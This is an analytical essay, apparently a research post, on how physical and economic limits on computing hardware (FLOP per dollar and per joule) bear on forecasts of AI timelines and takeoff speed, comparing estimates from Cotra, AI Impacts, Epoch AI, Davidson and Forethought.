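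The cap is six orders of magnitude, about half as many as hardware gained between the 1960s and the 2020s, and it does not come from a physical calculation. Cotra supports the first 20 years or so of the forecast with a list of possible improvements that together multiply FLOP/$ by 144. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, designs specialised for deep learning a factor of 6, and economic savings a factor of 8. If chips improve more slowly, manufacturers can spread research costs over more years of sales, buyers can keep each chip for longer, and larger production runs can lower costs further. An energy limit would not rule out any of these savings.

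A factor of 144 is 2.2 orders of magnitude, so about four more must come from somewhere else. Cotra mentions optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing, quantum computing and technologies nobody has thought of yet. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's caveats. Cotra regards the hardware forecasts as the numbers in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and had not interviewed any hardware experts about them. She also trusts them much less after about 2040, and most of any path to the cap lies after that date.

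In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 starting value to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP/$, because the A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. With the cap unchanged, this reduces the headroom to 5.4 orders of magnitude. Only the first correction reflects a better chip, so the distance to a cap in FLOP/$ can evidently change by most of an order of magnitude just from revised estimates of price and utilization.

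At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, Cotra's cap of 10^24 FLOP/$ would require at least 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/J, even with free hardware. That is six times the central CMOS limit for 4-bit numbers and nearly 100 times the limit for 16-bit numbers. Reaching the cap would therefore probably require either far cheaper electricity or a successor to CMOS. The cap is still about a thousandth of the Landauer-based cap, so basic physics doesn't rule it out.

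Critics have mostly disputed how fast Cotra expects computing prices to fall. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that prices had recently been halving every three to four years and would probably continue at that rate or fall more slowly as hardware neared physical limits. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median answers of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) implied a halving time of 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Hadshar attributes the long-run difference mainly to disagreement over how likely technologies such as optical computing were to cut prices. The tournament did not include a question about the maximum FLOP per dollar.

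### What prices have done

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published several studies of the price of computing. The studies measure past trends and do not estimate how much improvement remains. Their unit is FLOP per second per dollar of purchase price, which does not account for how long a chip is used.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) combined older datasets reaching back to the 1940s. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* looked at GPUs up to 2017 and found much slower progress, but no sign of further slowing within that period. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found three very different rates of progress for the same kind of hardware, depending on the type of arithmetic. The fastest was for 16-bit fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds in one instruction.

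| Source | Period | What a dollar buys | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1940s to about 2008 | FLOP/s | 7.7 years |
| AI Impacts | about 1990–2015 | FLOP/s or instructions per second | 4 years |
| AI Impacts | about 2011–2017 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 10–16 years |
| AI Impacts | recent years to 2020 | 32-bit FLOP/s | 17 years |
| AI Impacts | recent years to 2020 | 16-bit FLOP/s | 10 years |
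| AI Impacts | recent years to 2020 | 16-bit fused multiply-add | 5 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second | 5.8 years |
| Nesov | H100 to GB200, about two years | 16-bit FLOP/s, full system cost | 6.5 years |

The rates for 2020 show how easily a change in the kind of arithmetic can be mistaken for general progress. The best-known example is Huang's law, which Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists as a doubling of chip speed every 1.08 years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that the law covers only a few recent chip generations and mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4.

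Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* avoids most of this problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. By that measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, took over sales.

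The correction may be incomplete. If a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, halving the precision could allow four times as many operations from the same silicon, and the measure would still record a twofold gain. Nesov's comparison avoids this problem by holding precision at 16 bits, and it gives a 42% annual increase in operations per dollar, so lower precision doesn't seem to account for most of the recent improvement. A developer who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over those two years would have seen operations per dollar double every year.

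These rates are faster than the 32% a year that Cotra assumed, and much faster than her critics expected. But three years of data dominated by one change of chip generation can't show that the pace will last for decades. Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server or the electricity. It also uses manufacturing cost plus suppliers' margins for Google's and Amazon's chips but market prices for Nvidia's, so a shift in sales between them would change the trend even if the technology stayed the same.

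### The estimates side by side

The table gives headroom in orders of magnitude and includes two estimates not yet described. Veedrac expects transistor density to increase 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether stacking works. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm.

The entries range from zero to 8.6 mainly because they measure different things. The low estimates hold the chip design nearly fixed, while the highest allows any irreversible computer and assumes hardware costs nothing. The two rows for free hardware are upper bounds that no real purchase could reach. They also include about half an order of magnitude from using chips at full speed, because the GB200 baseline assumes they run at a third of peak.

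| Estimate | Quantity | Precision | Baseline | Headroom | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, CMOS limit | FLOP/J | 16-bit | H100, 2023 | 2.3 | Digital CMOS design |
| Forethought, Landauer-based limit | FLOP/J | 8-bit | March 2025 | 6.5 | Irreversible computing at room temperature |
| Forethought, current paradigm | Effective compute from better chips | Not specified | 2025 | about 2 | Current paradigm |
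| CMOS limit with free hardware | FLOP/$ | 16-bit | GB200, 2026 | 3.9 | CMOS design; electricity at $0.10/kWh |
| Landauer-based limit with free hardware | FLOP/$ | 16-bit | GB200, 2026 | 8.6 | Irreversible computing; electricity at $0.10/kWh |
| Epoch AI, GPU model | FLOP/s per GPU | 32-bit, no tensor cores | RTX 5090, 2025 | 0–1 | GPU architecture and approximate chip size |
| Veedrac, transistor density | Transistors per unit of chip area | Not applicable | 2021 | 1.3–2 | Transistor-based chips |
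| Cotra, gains over about 20 years | FLOP/$ | 16-bit moving to 8-bit | 2020 | 2.2 | Silicon chips |
| Cotra, cap (2020 version) | FLOP/$ | Mixed | 2025 forecast | 6.4 | Nothing explicit |
| Cotra, cap with 2022 starting value | FLOP/$ | Mixed | 2025 forecast | 5.4 | Nothing explicit |
| AI Impacts, price trends | FLOP/s per dollar | 32-bit and 16-bit | 2020 | No estimate | Not applicable |

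## How takeoff results depend on the ceiling

A ceiling changes Davidson's results only if hardware would otherwise improve enough to approach it. Whether it would depends largely on how much computation is needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Where the ceiling ranks

Davidson moved each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He lists the seven that matter most for takeoff speed, in order:

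1. The computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. How much efficiency research loses when more people work in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. How much the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research
7. How much smaller a training run can be if the finished AI has longer to think

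The list includes neither the ceiling nor r, the returns to hardware research. The list doesn't give effect sizes, so it doesn't show how many years the ceiling adds to takeoff or how far it moves the date of AGI.

Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, which it calls "superficial", is weaker evidence that the ceiling is unimportant than it seems. The code ranks parameters by the difference in takeoff length between their conservative and aggressive values, so a parameter with a narrow range can rank low even if takeoff length is sensitive to it. If Davidson's most conservative ceiling is still far above present hardware, the analysis didn't test a ceiling near the CMOS limit. It also changes one parameter at a time, which misses the effects of combinations, and a low ceiling should matter most when training requirements are high.

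Davidson and Epoch AI also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn parameters, a method called Monte Carlo analysis. Davidson says they sampled each parameter, which would include the ceiling if he gave it a range. Half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. No run could therefore use a ceiling below the conservative one. (The percentile ranges in Epoch AI's code would allow more extreme draws.)

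The median takeoff in these runs lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for full automation is 2043. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045, so the published median takeoff lengths differ by 0.7 years even without a deliberate change to the ceiling.

The takeoff figures also leave out runs in which AGI arrives after 2100, at least a tenth of the total. A very low ceiling could delay AGI that long, so the takeoff results may be missing the runs in which the ceiling matters most.

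### How much hardware progress the model uses

Davidson reports how fast hardware and software improve in the years before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks. These are the median doubling times:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP/$ (years) | Doubling time of software (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Interpolating between the rows gives a gain in FLOP/$ of about 1.7 orders of magnitude between ten years and one year before full automation. If the pace does not slow, FLOP/$ gains at least one more order of magnitude in the final year. With full automation in 2043, FLOP/$ would also have gained about one order of magnitude between 2022 and 2033, for a total of nearly four. This total is rough because the medians for different years can come from different runs.

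A ceiling two orders of magnitude above 2022 hardware would therefore rule out most of the surge in the last two years, and the decline in r would slow progress well before hardware reached the ceiling. Yet in the median result FLOP/$ doubles every 0.3 years just before full automation, which suggests that most runs used a considerably higher ceiling. The ceiling may rank low because Davidson's range lets hardware improve a lot before reaching it. If so, the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of a low ceiling.

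### Why training requirements matter

The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run as of July 2022 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more.

Suppose higher spending supplies five of the 11.5 orders of magnitude needed. This is roughly consistent with Davidson's estimates. Using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run could supply three or four, and 15 years of growth in the number of chips at 22% a year would add 1.4. Hardware and software must then supply the other 6.5. If the ceiling limits hardware to two, software has to supply at least 4.5.

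If hardware and software would otherwise have contributed equally, software now has to gain an extra 1.25 orders of magnitude. This would take about nine years at the 31% annual growth Davidson forecasts after the "wake up", or about four years if software efficiency doubled every year. AI that helped with the research would shorten both delays.

If AGI takes only 10^31 FLOP, hardware and software improvements must supply 1.5 orders of magnitude at the same spending. Hardware alone could supply that much even under the low ceiling, so the ceiling hardly matters. When Davidson reran the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved to 2033, which would give hardware less time to approach any ceiling.

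A second illustration shows how a ceiling slows progress before hardware reaches it. It uses the same made-up rule as the earlier example, in which r falls in a straight line from 5.2 to zero. If cumulative research spending grows at 17% a year, FLOP/$ grows at these rates:

| Improvement so far (orders of magnitude) | Annual growth with a ceiling at 2 | Annual growth with a ceiling at 6 |
|---|---|---|
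| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 66% |

Under the low ceiling, the first tenfold improvement in hardware FLOP per dollar takes 3.6 years, only nine months longer than under the high ceiling. The next half order of magnitude, which brings the total improvement to about thirtyfold, takes another 3.6 years, compared with 1.6 years under the high ceiling. The choice of ceiling would therefore make little difference to a takeoff that needs only a tenfold hardware improvement, but much more to one that needs a thirtyfold improvement.

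The low ceiling also weakens the feedback loop in which AI designs better chips. The loop stops accelerating by itself when r falls below 1.4. Under the straight-line rule, this happens after a 28-fold improvement with the low ceiling and about a 22,000-fold improvement with the high one.

### Effects before, during and after takeoff

The date of AGI depends on all the hardware progress up to that point. In Davidson's model runs, raising the training requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP delays full automation from 2044 to 2050, or about two years for each order of magnitude. At a similar rate, a ceiling that removed two orders of magnitude of hardware progress would delay full automation by about four years.

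The higher training requirement would probably have delayed AGI by more than six years if Davidson had held the effective FLOP gap fixed. He instead widened it from four to six orders of magnitude between those two runs. In his model, a wider gap makes AGI arrive sooner for a given training requirement, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks is developed earlier and has more time to speed up research.

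Takeoff length depends only on progress within the gap. At the median doubling times, hardware improves by about 1.9 orders of magnitude and software by 2.6 in the last three years before full automation. If hardware had stopped improving before those three years, software progress at its final-year pace would take a little over a year to make up the loss, so a three-year takeoff would last just over four years. The effect could be larger, because less computation also means less AI labour for software research, or smaller if developers responded by building more chips.

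Davidson expects rapid progress after AGI, mainly from software. He thinks it would take less than a year to go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One reason is that AGIs would increase software research effort more than tenfold. A low hardware ceiling wouldn't prevent this if enough chips were already available.

Low training requirements make the ceiling less important before AGI but can make it more important afterwards. Davidson calculates that if training AGI takes 10^36 FLOP, the world will have enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies. If training takes less than 10^28 FLOP, there may be too few chips to run enough AGIs to speed up research much. Better hardware would then be valuable, and a low ceiling would limit how many AGIs the existing stock of chips could eventually run.

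The ceiling has less effect on economic output because output also requires machines and buildings. Davidson's "wild guess" is that even unlimited AGIs would raise GDP only about sixfold if physical capital stayed the same. More computation would add little to output until physical capital grew too.

### Whether software can make up the difference

The first illustration assumes that software keeps improving when hardware does not. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that much software progress may consist of finding algorithms that suit larger amounts of computation. If so, a ceiling on hardware would slow software progress too.

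The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a test of this idea that Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman commissioned. The test compared two chess programs, Fritz from 1998 and Stockfish from 2021, at different amounts of computation. If the objection is right, the newer program's advantage should grow with more computation.

Whether the chess results support the objection depends on how the software is compared. Stockfish led Fritz by about 1,000 points on the Elo scale of playing strength at the older hardware scale, but by only about 800 with 100 times as much computation, which counts against the objection. However, the computation Stockfish needed to match Fritz was about 100 times less at the old scale and about 500 times less at the new one, which supports it. The second comparison is more relevant to the model because effective compute measures software by how much computation it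 saves, though one pair of chess programs is weak evidence about AI training.

Davidson also considers whether a shortage of computation for experiments would stop software progress. If an improvement lets researchers run the same AI with half the computation, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Experiments would become a bottleneck only if each doubling of efficiency required more than twice as many experiments as the last. This argument is weaker for improvements that make AI more capable, since researchers may need to test larger systems.

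In a "software-only singularity", software progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. He lowers his probability of this from about 85% to 70% because of experiments, and then to 65% because of Christiano's objection. If it happens, he expects it to last for two to three orders of magnitude, which is less than the 4.5 required in the illustration with a low ceiling. Software could still improve more slowly afterwards.

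Total computation can still grow after FLOP/$ reaches its ceiling, because firms can build more chips and use more of them in each training run. Algorithms that benefit from scale could keep improving as long as that expansion continues.

### Limits in later models

Forethought uses physical limits to ask how far AI progress could go, while Davidson uses a limit to slow it down. It considers three ways to increase effective compute, and adds their limits together in orders of magnitude. The last column below replaces its estimate of about six orders of magnitude for chip technology with its estimate of two for the current paradigm:

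| What improves | Total gain in effective compute | Total with current-paradigm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 |
| Those plus chip production, using energy on Earth | 23 | 19 |
| Those plus chip production, using all the sun's energy | 32 | 28 |

The software figure starts from a comparison with human learning. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and guesses that GPT-6 would take 10^29, five orders of magnitude more. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, for a total of 9 to 15. This assumes that each GPT-6 computation is as useful as one in the brain. Forethought made that guess before the model existed.

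For production, Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold, for a combined gain of about five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy would add about nine more. In this calculation, energy ultimately limits production, so the relevant measure of chip quality is FLOP/J, and chip prices don't affect the result.

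The choice of chip limit changes the totals by a factor of 10,000, but the uncertainty about software is larger. The totals are limits on how large the gains could eventually be, not forecasts of how fast they will come. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, lets users change the limit on hardware efficiency and makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the model, Greenblatt thinks GATE better models how money from AI automation pays for new chip factories. Modelling this well matters more under a low ceiling, because building more chips becomes the main way to get more physical computation.

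Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes the distance to the limits of software one of its three main parameters, so its forecasts can show directly how a closer limit would change the results. Davidson's list of seven parameters can't show this for hardware.

### A forecast for 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, even a low ceiling is unlikely to have much effect before such AI arrives. The lowest estimate that applies to AI chips is the CMOS limit for 16-bit numbers, which leaves about 1.3 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency after late 2026. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, FLOP/$ would gain less than 0.2 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. Even if FLOP/$ doubled in that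 time, the gain would be only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

If FLOP/$ has the same 1.3 orders of magnitude left and r falls linearly from its present value, hardware at the end of 2027 would be less than 10% worse than if r had stayed constant. New research could also do little to change the chips available by then, because manufacturers need time to turn designs into products. A ceiling could still matter soon afterwards, when AIs began to improve chips faster than people had.
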